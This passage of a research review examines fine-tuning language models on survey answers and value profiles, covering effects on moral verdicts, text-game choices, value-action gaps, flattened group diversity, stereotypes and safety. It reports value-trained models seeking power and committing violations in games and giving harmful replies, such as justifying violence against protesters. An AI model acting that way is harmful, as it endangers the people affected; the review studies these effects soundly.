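Lowering a value is convenient for an experiment, but a developer would often want to raise one. To give the woman in Lagos advice that takes family duty more seriously, a model would have to give some values more weight than it does now. Nie and colleagues also tried raising values, by training the models to give a value's statements a 6. Verdicts moved in the intended direction by 0.61 for Falcon, 3.61 for Llama and 2.11 for Qwen, compared with 5.02, 10.54 and 18.33 for lowering the same ten values. They point out that the models already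 rate most values highly, which leaves little room to raise them.

For the Lagos case, the results for individual values are more discouraging than the averages. In the study's scheme, respect for elders falls under conformity and loyalty to custom falls under tradition. Raising conformity had an effect of less than one point in every model, and in two models the effect was in the wrong direction. Raising tradition had an effect of about one point or less, measured on only 31 posts and indistinguishable from chance. Raising security moved verdicts in the wrong direction in both Falcon and Qwen.

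Nie and colleagues also compared their training with two alternatives that used the same statements. For DPO, they paired each statement with one expressing an opposing value and trained the model to prefer the opposing one for the target value. For activation steering, which involves no training, they recorded the model's internal activity on statements for and against a value, then added the average difference to its activity while it answered.

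| Method | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |
| DPO | 1.13 | −3.59 | 0.29 |
| Steering, attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| Steering, whole blocks | −0.75 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Training on ratings clearly worked best here. The result shows that exposing a model to value statements and rewarding the opposite view isn't enough by itself to change its verdicts. It doesn't show that DPO is a poor way to change a model's judgements in general, because DPO usually trains on pairs of full replies rather than single sentences about one's values.

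### Choices in text games

Verdicts on other people's behaviour are still some way from choices. For those, Nie and colleagues used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games. Each turn shows a scene and a numbered list of actions, and the model answers with a number. The prompt tells it to complete achievements and score as many points as possible. Annotations on the games record harmful acts and power-seeking. The researchers lowered either achievement or power and compared the results with those of the control:

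| Measure | Value lowered | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | Achievement | −7.30 | −3.08 | −9.55 |
| Game score | Power | +6.64 | −2.21 | −5.20 |
| Raw points | Achievement | −19.50 | −2.07 | −29.13 |
| Raw points | Power | +8.23 | −2.73 | −24.47 |
| Power-seeking | Achievement | −3.76 | −2.06 | +0.61 |
| Power-seeking | Power | 0.00 | +5.45 | −1.69 |
| Violations | Achievement | −4.95 | −0.54 | −1.43 |
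| Violations | Power | −2.12 | +3.26 | −3.25 |

Nie and colleagues regard achievement as their clearest case. Models trained to rate it low scored fewer points in the games, as one would expect of a player who doesn't care about winning. However, training Falcon to rate power low reduced its raw score almost as much, and in Llama the reduction was slightly larger than for achievement. The drop was specific to achievement only in Qwen. Any training of this kind may just have made Falcon and Llama somewhat worse at the games, or less responsive to the instruction to score points. Their scores on general tests also fell slightly, by 1.3 to 2.3 points on the MMLU exam.

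Training models to rate power lower had no consistent effect, and Llama sought more power afterwards. Nie and colleagues suggest that this is because the survey statements describe respectable forms of power, such as authority, wealth and a good reputation, while the games measure domination and harm. If so, a developer can't assume that the name of a value means the same thing in a questionnaire as in a test of behaviour.

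### How far these results reach

The study shows that training a model on single-digit ratings can change its judgements about situations that don't look like a survey. No one has shown this for CultureLLM. The study doesn't show that survey fine-tuning improves a model's advice, which would be a much stronger result.

The experimenters chose the ratings, and a rating of 1 for every statement about benevolence is far more extreme than anything a real population would report. Answers from an actual survey would probably shift verdicts less. The ratings are also in the first person. Training a model to predict a population's answers instead, as Cao and colleagues did, would probably shift verdicts even less, though nobody has tested this on the same posts.

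Nie and colleagues also didn't test open-ended responses. The verdicts and game moves all come from fixed lists, and the researchers leave advice, dialogue and long-form writing for future work. They warn against using the method as "a standalone safety or alignment mechanism", especially where the stakes are high.

### Whether a survey answer measures a value

All of this assumes that a model's ratings tell us something about its values. There are good reasons to doubt that, and the most direct is that the order of the answer options affects which one a model picks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, from small early ones to GPT-4. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled A, and the smallest did so most strongly.

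To remove this bias, the researchers asked each question with the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders) and averaged the results. The base models then gave nearly equal shares to every option, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more, but they weren't reliably closer to those of the American public. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census figures than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

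This offers a dull explanation for some striking results. Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options. Group X splits 50–50 on the question and group Y splits 90–10. The model's divergence from X is zero, and its divergence from Y is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51\text{ nats}.$$

The model appears to represent group X much better than group Y, although its answers don't depend on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on opinion surveys too, including the World Values Survey and the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used. The base models seemed to resemble people with low incomes and people with moderate views, the groups whose answers are closest to an even split across the options. The models seemed to represent widowed people and those over 65 badly, and the answers of these groups are among the furthest from an even split.

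Santurkar and colleagues had tested for order effects by shuffling the options. Scores dropped a little, but the ranking of models and the groups they resembled stayed the same. The result for groups is compatible with an explanation based on how evenly each group's answers split, since shuffling doesn't change that. The result for models conflicts with the finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that most differences between models vanished after their correction, probably because the methods differ. If a model nearly always picks option A, using one random order per question still leaves almost all its probability on a single answer, while averaging over many orders spreads that probability out.

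The census questions are an odd choice for measuring opinions because they ask about things like sex and health insurance. A language model has neither, so choosing each option equally often may be its most sensible response. The results on opinion surveys are therefore more damaging.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably stop a model's answers from shifting when the answer scale is reversed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for a small model, both with persona prompts and with adapters trained to imitate demographic groups. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both cases, which suggests that the bias comes from the underlying model. An effect of that size could easily obscure the difference between two countries, but it is too small to explain the results of Nie and colleagues, whose held-out ratings fell by 0.45 to 0.51 on the same scale. Their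 training did change the ratings, but it remains unclear how the ratings relate to behaviour.

### Stated values and actions

Several teams have compared the values stated by models not tuned on survey data with the actions those models choose or recommend. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) presents a set of 14,784 actions that express agreement or disagreement with 56 values, across 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, family and health. The researchers asked seven models whether they endorsed a value in a given setting and, separately, which of two actions they would take. In one case about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value of social power but picked the action that expressed it.

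The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases. That rate is low partly because the models agree with most values most of the time. On a score that counts only how well the disagreements match, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.3, the models ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Consistency was also lower for some African and Asian countries than for Western ones; GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.54 for Nigeria.

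Choosing between two ready-made actions is itself rather like a survey. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* used free text, and its 4,941 scenarios come close to the case of the woman in Lagos, because in each one somebody asks for guidance with a personal or ethical problem. For every scenario, the model first states whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten Schwartz values. Separately, it writes the advice, either straight away or after four steps of written reasoning. Another model then reads the advice and records which values it encourages or discourages. The agreement scores below run from 0 to 1 and come from 500 of the scenarios:

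| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

The models' stated values predict their advice only weakly, and reasoning reduced the agreement in three of the four models. For GPT-4o, agreement on benevolence and self-direction was near chance, even though its answers nearly always favoured advice that encourages them. Some of this mismatch may be harmless. The scoring treats a value that never comes up as neutral, but a helpful reply to a question about a landlord needn't express benevolence, even if the model would endorse it when asked.

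The same paper tested whether having other models check and rewrite the output would close the gap. Rewriting the finished advice raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.451 to 0.577. Correcting only the reasoning and letting the model write new advice from it raised agreement from 0.432 to 0.444. The same judge guided the rewriting and scored the results, which inflates the first gain, but human readers preferred the rewritten advice in about two thirds of the comparisons where they had a preference. Survey training is also an indirect way to change advice, because it changes survey answers first, so the small gain from correcting the reasoning is a bad sign for it.

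Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from many more models in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They converted items from personality questionnaires into 2,262 situations in which a user needs advice, and let 25 models answer freely. The models' ratings on the questionnaire items poorly predicted their recommendations. For instance, many agreed that one should think before acting but often recommended the impulsive option. Models below 25 billion parameters, the size that most survey-tuning studies use, often did no better than chance at recommending what nearly all human annotators preferred.

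People also make choices that don't match the values they state. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and 55 people, and found a correlation of 0.3 between the models' questionnaire values and their choices in scenarios taken from Reddit. For the people, the correlation was 0.4. The gap therefore doesn't prove that a model has no values, any more than it would for a person. But a correlation of 0.3 means the ratings account for only about 9% of the variation in the models' choices, so predictions based on them will often be wrong.

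Researchers also disagree about what should count as an action. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) criticises a 2025 experiment by Gu, Wang and Han that treated a model's answers to moral questions set in a concrete context as revealed preferences, because the cases were still hypothetical and not choices the model plausibly believed it was facing. The same objection applies to the Reddit verdicts and to the ready-made actions in the study by Shen and colleagues. It applies less to written advice, because models give advice in ordinary use. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred from the choices how they traded one kind of error against another. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

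Training might change ratings and advice together even if the two are only weakly linked in untrained models, and the Reddit verdicts suggest that something like this can happen. But one can't use the change in ratings to estimate the change in behaviour. When Nie and colleagues lowered security, the ratings fell by about three points in both Llama and Qwen, but the verdicts shifted five times as far in Qwen as in Llama. When they lowered hedonism in Falcon, the held-out ratings didn't change but the verdicts did, though on only 20 posts.

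## Whether survey fine-tuning reduces bias

Whether survey fine-tuning reduces bias depends on the kind of bias. It usually brings a model's average answers closer to those of the people in its training data, but it can push them further from everyone else's. Some training methods also make simulated people agree with one another far more than real people do. No published study appears to compare the same model's stereotypes, unequal treatment or political slant in ordinary text before and after survey fine-tuning.

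### Average answers

Most of the studies that improved average answers trained on broad samples of countries or groups. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, Antoni Czolgowski and Abel Iyasele instead trained only on the groups that a model matched worst. They tested three open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B from the United States, Bielik 11B from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China. They defined 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times per group how important God is in such a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The groups came from the United States, China and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the latest wave of the WVS has no Polish data. The average human answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China.

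Error here is the Wasserstein distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Before fine-tuning, none of the models matched its home country best. Qwen did worst on Chinese groups, with an error of 0.436, because it mostly answered 7 or 8 even for them.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained LoRA adapters for Bielik and Qwen on each model's five worst-matched groups. Bielik's five were all American and Qwen's were all Chinese. The training data were these groups' most common answers to 200 or so other WVS questions, none of them about religion, and training took less than 15 minutes. The distance to human answers changed as follows, with a minus sign for an improvement:

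| Groups | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five targets, although nothing in its training data concerned religion. But its match with Chinese groups became much worse. The five groups it matched worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the bias from one culture to another. The match also became slightly worse overall, as the average distance across all 63 groups rose by about 0.013 for Bielik and 0.018 for Qwen.

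The adapter seems to have raised Bielik's answers for every population, which improved the match with religious populations and worsened it with a secular one. Qwen's answers for Chinese people were already far too high, so their growing distance from the real answers means that they rose further. Higher answers would also bring the model closer to Americans, 39% of whom chose 10. This explanation is simpler than the paper's suggestion that training on Chinese answers pushed ratings down and the model's earlier training on human feedback counteracted it. If both models gave higher answers after training on such different populations, the adapters probably learned a habit, such as favouring high numbers, more than they learned about Americans or the Chinese. Training each model on both sets of answers would test this.

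All of this rests on one survey question. Czolgowski and Iyasele did not test the models on anything outside the survey.

### Spread within a country

A model can get a country's average right and still make its people far too alike. The clearest evidence comes from *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a September 2026 preprint by Rojin Ziaei, which has not been replicated. Ziaei's main measure is dispersion retention, the model's standard deviation divided by the human one, calculated for each country and question. A value of 1 means that simulated people vary as much as real ones, and 0 means that they all give the same answer. Suppose four people answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. These are some ways to simulate them, in the same order:

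| Simulated answers | Correct | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 of 4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the spread and the distribution are perfect but every individual answer is wrong. Dispersion retention only measures how much people vary, so it needs to be read together with the other two scores.

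Ziaei used WVS respondents from five WEIRD countries (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States) and seven others (Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria). The model predicts a respondent's answer, as a single number, from a description of about 60 words covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and broad values. The training set had 100,000 answers to 15 questions, and the test set had 10,000 answers to six others. The test questions were about the importance of family, men as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions, confidence in the government, homosexuality, and whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife.

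The main model was Tulu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The institute released the intermediate versions too, so Ziaei could measure the spread at each stage of training:

| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Retention, all | Retention, WEIRD | Retention, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
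| Tulu 3 after instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tulu 3 after general DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| The same model after WVS training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

WVS training made the model more accurate and brought its distributions closer to the human ones, but it also reduced the spread of its answers. The share of spread retained after training varied widely by country, from between 0.70 and 0.87 in the WEIRD countries to 0.60 in China, 0.28 in Indonesia, 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens in conversation, but if it did, a woman in Lagos would get advice meant for one typical Nigerian.

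Survey training is responsible for only part of this. General instruction tuning had already cut retention from 1.22 to 0.59 and opened the gap between WEIRD and other countries, while adding less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some of the lost spread was excess, since the base model's answers varied more than people's do. But without any survey training, the base model was about as close to the human distributions (a distance of 0.52) as the survey-tuned model (0.55). Much of the improvement from survey training offset the effects of instruction tuning, as with the Llama models of Cao and colleagues.

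The accuracy scores are also less impressive when compared with simple guessing. Always giving a question's most common answer would score 52.6%, which is better than Tulu did before WVS training. Giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2%, which is better than Tulu did afterwards, though this method has the advantage of using the test answers to find the most common one. Guessing this way has a dispersion retention of zero, so a model can become more accurate by answering more like this, even though its dispersion retention falls.

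### How much spread to expect

A respondent's description doesn't determine her answer, so even a very good model will lose some spread if it gives one best guess per person. If $X$ is the description and $Y$ the answer, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\right]+\operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]\right).$$

The first term is the disagreement among people who share a description, and the second is the variation between descriptions. A model that gives each description its average answer can reproduce only the second term. Ziaei estimates from the full WVS data that such a model's retention would be about 0.31, so the tuned model's overall score of 0.50 isn't by itself a sign that something went wrong.

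Nigeria's 0.11 is more informative because its benchmark is 0.31. Ethiopia and Kenya also fall below their benchmarks. For these three countries, the model's answers miss differences that it could have predicted from the descriptions. The WEIRD countries are at roughly twice their benchmarks, so the model's answers for Germans vary more than their descriptions justify. Some of that extra variation is probably noise, though it may look fairer to Germans.

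The Nigerian figure is also an average over just six questions. On the question about wife-beating, the tuned Tulu answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, which makes its retention zero in every country. Real answers averaged 2.23 in Nigeria and 3.44 in Kenya on a scale from 1 to 10. WVS training may not be the cause, since GPT-4o gave the same answer every time without it, and a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, kept a retention of 1.02 on this question after the same kind of training. On the importance of family, people nearly all agree, so losing the remaining spread does little harm. (Whether a model should reproduce approval of wife-beating at all is a separate dispute.)

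Two of the six test questions also contribute to the value scores in the descriptions, so the descriptions partly revealed the answers to those questions. Without those two questions, Tulu's retention still fell from 0.50 to 0.43.

### Flattening in free text

Models also flatten groups when they write freely, without any survey training. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) showed this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared written answers from 3,200 Americans with those of four models, including GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The models were told to speak as a member of one of 16 groups based on race, gender, age and disability. Some questions covered what it is like to belong to the group, and others covered political topics such as immigration.

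In nearly every comparison, 100 answers from a model varied less than 100 answers from people. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three. When asked to speak as a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Human participants also pointed out that non-binary people don't all use the same pronouns. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't help much, because the model began to write nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

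Wang and colleagues blame the training loss. They argue that cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, rewards a model for producing the more likely text and so erases differences within a group. Ziaei makes a similar argument about survey answers. Neither version is quite right. Suppose 60% of the people who share a description answer yes and 40% answer no. If the model gives "yes" a probability of $p$, its average cross-entropy loss is

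$$-0.6\ln p-0.4\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.6$. A model that was certain of "yes" would have an infinite loss. Given enough data, cross-entropy therefore pushes a model towards the real split. If a model trained this way gives answers that are too similar, the cause must lie elsewhere, for instance in later training on human feedback, in too little data about the group, or in how software picks the answers.

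### Why DPO reduces the spread

Ziaei trained Tulu on WVS answers with DPO, which does reward a model for sharpening its answers. As in the work of Kolluri and colleagues, the preferred answer in each pair is a respondent's real one. In the example above, "yes" is the preferred answer in 60% of the pairs. If the model starts with even odds, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{no}}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}\approx 0.405.$$

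The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Ziaei set it to 0.05. At that value, a 60–40 split among real people gives ideal odds of $e^{0.405/0.05}$, or about 3,300 to 1, so the model would almost always choose the majority answer. Actual training may stop well short of this, but it moves the model in that direction.

The results for Qwen 3.5 9B fit this account. Its retention was 0.73 before WVS training, 0.68 after ordinary fine-tuning on individual answers and 0.62 after DPO. Kolluri and colleagues got a poorer distributional match from DPO, which also fits.

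It could also explain why drawing answers at random didn't bring the spread back. The main tests used temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. At temperature 1, software draws each answer with the probability the model assigns to it, which would restore some variety if the model had merely been unsure between two answers. For the tuned Tulu, this changed only 3.7% of the answers and moved retention from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model trained with DPO, it changed 7.1% and moved retention from 0.62 to 0.65. Neither model's distance to the human distributions improved.

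Ziaei did not run this test on the Qwen model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, even though that is the model whose probabilities should, in theory, preserve the disagreement among people with the same description. The experiments show that DPO on single answers can cause a lasting collapse, but not that every kind of training on single answers does.

### Attempts to restore the spread

Ziaei also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers changed almost nothing, with accuracy going from 38.4% to 38.6% and retention from 0.73 to 0.70.

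A second reward was meant to reflect the human distribution. An answer earned its share among real respondents in that country, divided by the share of the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but retention fell to 0.21, the lowest of any model in the study. A small calculation shows why. Suppose 45% of people choose A, 35% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always answers A earns the full reward of 1. A model that copies the human shares earns

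$$0.45\times 1+0.35\times\frac{0.35}{0.45}+0.20\times\frac{0.20}{0.45}\approx 0.81.$$

The reward therefore favours a model that ignores minorities, as Ziaei acknowledges. This reward's failure is weak evidence about rewards that measure how well a whole set of answers matches the population.

Mixing two models worked somewhat better. Ziaei sent 95% of the test questions to the tuned Tulu and a random 5% to the untuned Qwen. On test answers not used to choose this proportion, retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the distance to the human distributions fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%. Retention for Nigeria rose from 0.13 to 0.36. But the untuned Qwen was right only 39% of the time, so much of the added variety consists of wrong answers given to people at random, and the mixture gives little information about which Nigerians disagree.

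Another option is to ask the model for the distribution directly. When GPT-4o estimated the share of people who would choose each answer, and software drew answers from those shares, its retention on the wife-beating question rose from 0 to 1.02. Across all six questions, retention rose too far, from 0.61 to 1.34, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 39.5%. Ziaei tried this only on GPT-4o, so it isn't known whether a survey-tuned model could still estimate the shares well.

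### Whether training on whole distributions avoids the problem

The most obvious remedy is to train on the shares themselves, as Cao and colleagues did. This should protect disagreement within a country, and it is closely related to ordinary training on individual answers. For human shares $P$ and model shares $Q$,

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\sum_i P_i\ln Q_i+\sum_i P_i\ln P_i.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and the second doesn't depend on the model. Training on a thousand individual answers therefore has the same ideal result as training on the share of each answer, provided the model sees all the answers and not only the most common one. Suh and colleagues showed that this condition matters when they trained a version on only the most common answers.

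Cao and colleagues compared several losses on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The average score was 0.613 before tuning and rose to 0.823 with the Kullback–Leibler loss, 0.778 with a loss they call cross-entropy, 0.771 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 0.756 with the Wasserstein distance. By the formula above, cross-entropy on the full answer shares should have done as well as the Kullback–Leibler loss, so their version probably used a single answer as the target, though it still scored much higher than the model without survey training.

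However, a loss on whole distributions doesn't guarantee that countries remain different from one another. In the earlier example of two invented countries, 80% of people agree with a statement in one and 20% in the other. A model that can only weakly tell the countries apart gets the lowest loss by making its predictions closer together, perhaps 60% and 40%. People within each simulated country then disagree more than they really do, but the gap between the countries shrinks from 60 points to 20.

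In Cao and colleagues' study, tuning made the instruction-tuned Llama's predictions more alike across countries and the base version's slightly less alike, and the two ended up at about the same level. Cao and colleagues conclude that tuning improves sensitivity to national differences, but this measure supports that only for the base model. The smaller differences between countries in the instruction-tuned model may be harmless, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one letter will seem to distinguish sharply between countries whenever its top letter changes, even for no good reason.

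Training on distributions should avoid the collapse that Ziaei found within countries, but it can still make countries too similar. Cao and colleagues didn't measure dispersion retention, and Ziaei didn't train on distributions, so nobody has compared the two approaches on the same model and questions.

### Stereotypes and unequal treatment

A common test for stereotypes is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Each item consists of a description of a situation involving people from different groups and a question about them. For example, the situation might involve an older and a younger job applicant, and the question might be which of them is bad with computers. In the ambiguous items, the description doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. A model that picks the older applicant is relying on a stereotype.

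No published study seems to have run BBQ, or a similar test, on a model before and after survey fine-tuning. The nearest results come from models that were not trained on survey answers, and they suggest that fine-tuning can reduce stereotyping. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested a model fine-tuned to follow rational and moral preferences. The model got 97% of the ambiguous items right, and the same share of those where the passage contains the answer. When it chose a group instead of "unknown", it went against the stereotype 57% of the time, compared with 18% for OpenAI's o1. Czolgowski and Iyasele also cite Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which a model trained on principles from members of the public showed less bias in all nine of BBQ's categories.

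Survey training could make BBQ scores worse because it teaches a model to infer opinions from someone's age, sex, education or nationality, and BBQ's ambiguous items penalise inferences about individuals from such traits. Survey datasets also tend to leave out people who didn't answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele removed "don't know" responses and Cao and colleagues dropped refusals, so the training never rewards a model for answering "can't tell". However, a model may apply what it learned only to survey prompts, in which case its BBQ score would hardly change.

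Survey training might also reduce one kind of misrepresentation. Wang and colleagues found that models sometimes portray a group more as outsiders imagine it than as its members describe themselves. For example, GPT-4's answer to a question about immigration, written as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. Across all four models, non-binary people and people with impaired vision were among the groups most often portrayed this way. The researchers attribute this to web text rarely recording who wrote it, so that much of the training text about a group comes from outsiders. They make no claim about models trained on data that link a writer's identity to the text. Survey data make a similar link, since the answers come from members of the group. But an answer such as "somewhat agree" doesn't show how people describe their own lives, so survey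 training may not help much with free text. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a survey-tuned model.

The closest evidence on unequal treatment is Kolluri and colleagues' finding that prediction accuracy became more even across demographic groups, but this doesn't show how a model would treat those groups. CultureLLM's tests don't show this either. Some of them measure whether a model can recognise bias in other people's posts, which it can do well without treating people equally itself.

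### Political slant

Survey training can change which option a model picks on a political question. Nobody seems to have compared the free text a model writes on political topics before and after such training, so its effect on the slant of an essay or a summary is unknown.

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right and an authoritarian–libertarian axis, from six models without survey training. Telling a model to answer as a person of a certain gender, class or political orientation shifted its positions considerably. But the written justifications were more alike than the chosen options suggested, with the same arguments recurring. Survey fine-tuning might likewise change which options a model chooses without changing the arguments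 it makes.

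## Effects on safety and on values that were not trained

Training a model on people's values can change behaviour that seems unrelated to those values, making the model either more or less safe. In the study closest to survey fine-tuning, models trained on value profiles produced toxic text nearly twice as often as the model without this training. In a later study, models trained on values such as honesty refused harmful requests more often. Neither study used a whole population's answers as training data, so the implications for survey fine-tuning depend on why the results differ.

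### Toxic text after training on value profiles

Choi, Lee and colleagues used the value injection method of Kang and colleagues to train 154 versions of Llama 2 7B, each with its own profile of Schwartz values. In 14 artificial profiles, one value or group of related values had the top rating of 6 and all others had a 1. The other 140 profiles came from the European Social Survey respondents closest to the artificial profiles, ten for each, so their values are unusually lopsided and don't represent Europeans in general. Besides ratings, the training used about 8,000 arguments for and against positions on social issues, each labeled with the values behind it.

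Two of the safety tests had the model continue unfinished sentences. In the toxicity test, it wrote ten continuations for each of 3,000 toxic prompts, and an automatic scorer counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. In the test on social groups, 17,700 prompts began by describing someone from an often disliked group, and a classifier counted the continuations that were negative about that group. The researchers also trained Llama on four datasets unrelated to values, and tried putting the profile in the prompt without any training:

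| Version of Llama 2 7B | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Negative continuations about groups |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Trained on Alpaca (instructions) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Trained on Dolly (instructions) | 5.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained on grammar correction | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Trained on Samsum (summaries of chats) | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Value profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 16.3% |
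| Trained on value profiles (average) | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The comparison with models trained on other data matters most, because it separates the effect of the values from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Value training stands out on toxicity, since three of the four other datasets made Llama much less toxic and the fourth left it about the same. All the training increased negative statements about groups, and Samsum increased them more than value training did. The four unrelated datasets average 16.4% on this test, so training on other data would be expected to add about 8.8 of the 10.9 points that value training added. Choi and colleagues describe the risks as "slightly" higher than those of other fine-tuned models, which fits the results on groups but understates the difference in toxicity.

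It isn't clear that the values caused the extra toxicity. Choi and colleagues ran the training arguments through the toxicity scorer and found only five that scored above 50%, so the models weren't copying abuse. But none of the comparison datasets trains a model to argue about contentious issues, and a model trained to take sides might use harsher language whatever its values. Putting the profiles in the prompt hardly changed toxicity, although it more than doubled the negative statements about groups. This is only weak evidence that the arguments were the cause, because prompting reproduced the profiles less accurately than training did (an error of 0.108 on a values questionnaire, compared with 0.076). Training on the same arguments with the value labels shuffled would be a better control.

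The effect may also depend on model size. Choi and colleagues repeated the group test with two versions of Gemma 3. Value training raised the share of negative continuations from 6.8% to 19.6% in the 1-billion-parameter version, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Which values went with which harms

To link values to particular harms, Choi and colleagues gave the 154 models 1,030 harmful requests in 25 categories and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They then used regression to estimate how the share of harmful replies varied with each value.

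Models that rated hedonism highly gave more harmful replies about sexual content and physical harm. Those that rated power highly produced more hate speech and discrimination but less content involving deception, violence and terrorism. High ratings for achievement were associated with less hate speech, and high ratings for security with less help with shady financial schemes. Choi and colleagues cite studies that found similar patterns in people, such as a link between hedonism and delinquency, and conclude that the models behave somewhat like people with the same values.

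Some of the results fit that account poorly. Universalism, the value of tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare, was associated with more deception, which Choi and colleagues say needs further investigation. They attribute the link between power and less violence to the training data, where the arguments labelled with power are often arguments for preventing violence. If so, the model learned the content of these arguments rather than how people who care about power behave. Some of the associations may also be due to chance. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 coefficients, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no value had any effect.

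The sample replies suggest a simpler source of harm, which is that the models may have learned to give reasons for whatever they read. Choi and colleagues print eight replies to illustrate the links, and five begin with "Because". One model, asked for tweets glorifying violence against protesters, gave reasons why violence is sometimes necessary. Another, asked a racist question about Black History Month, answered as if the premise were true. A model that has learned to do this could reply this way whatever values it was trained on. Eight selected examples are weak evidence, but the possibility is worth checking because survey answers contain no arguments.

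### Telling a model to disregard a value

Choi and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no further training. They took the three categories with the strongest positive links to a value and added a sentence to the prompt that told the model to disregard that value. They compared this with a standard instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant with the harmful request):

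| Request, and the linked value | Untrained | Value-trained | Value-trained, safety instruction | Value-trained, told to disregard the value | Value-trained, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content (self-direction) | 4.31 | 4.10 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.43 |
| Deception (universalism) | 3.51 | 3.43 | 2.91 | 2.69 | 2.54 |
| Political campaigning (universalism) | 3.94 | 3.50 | 2.87 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

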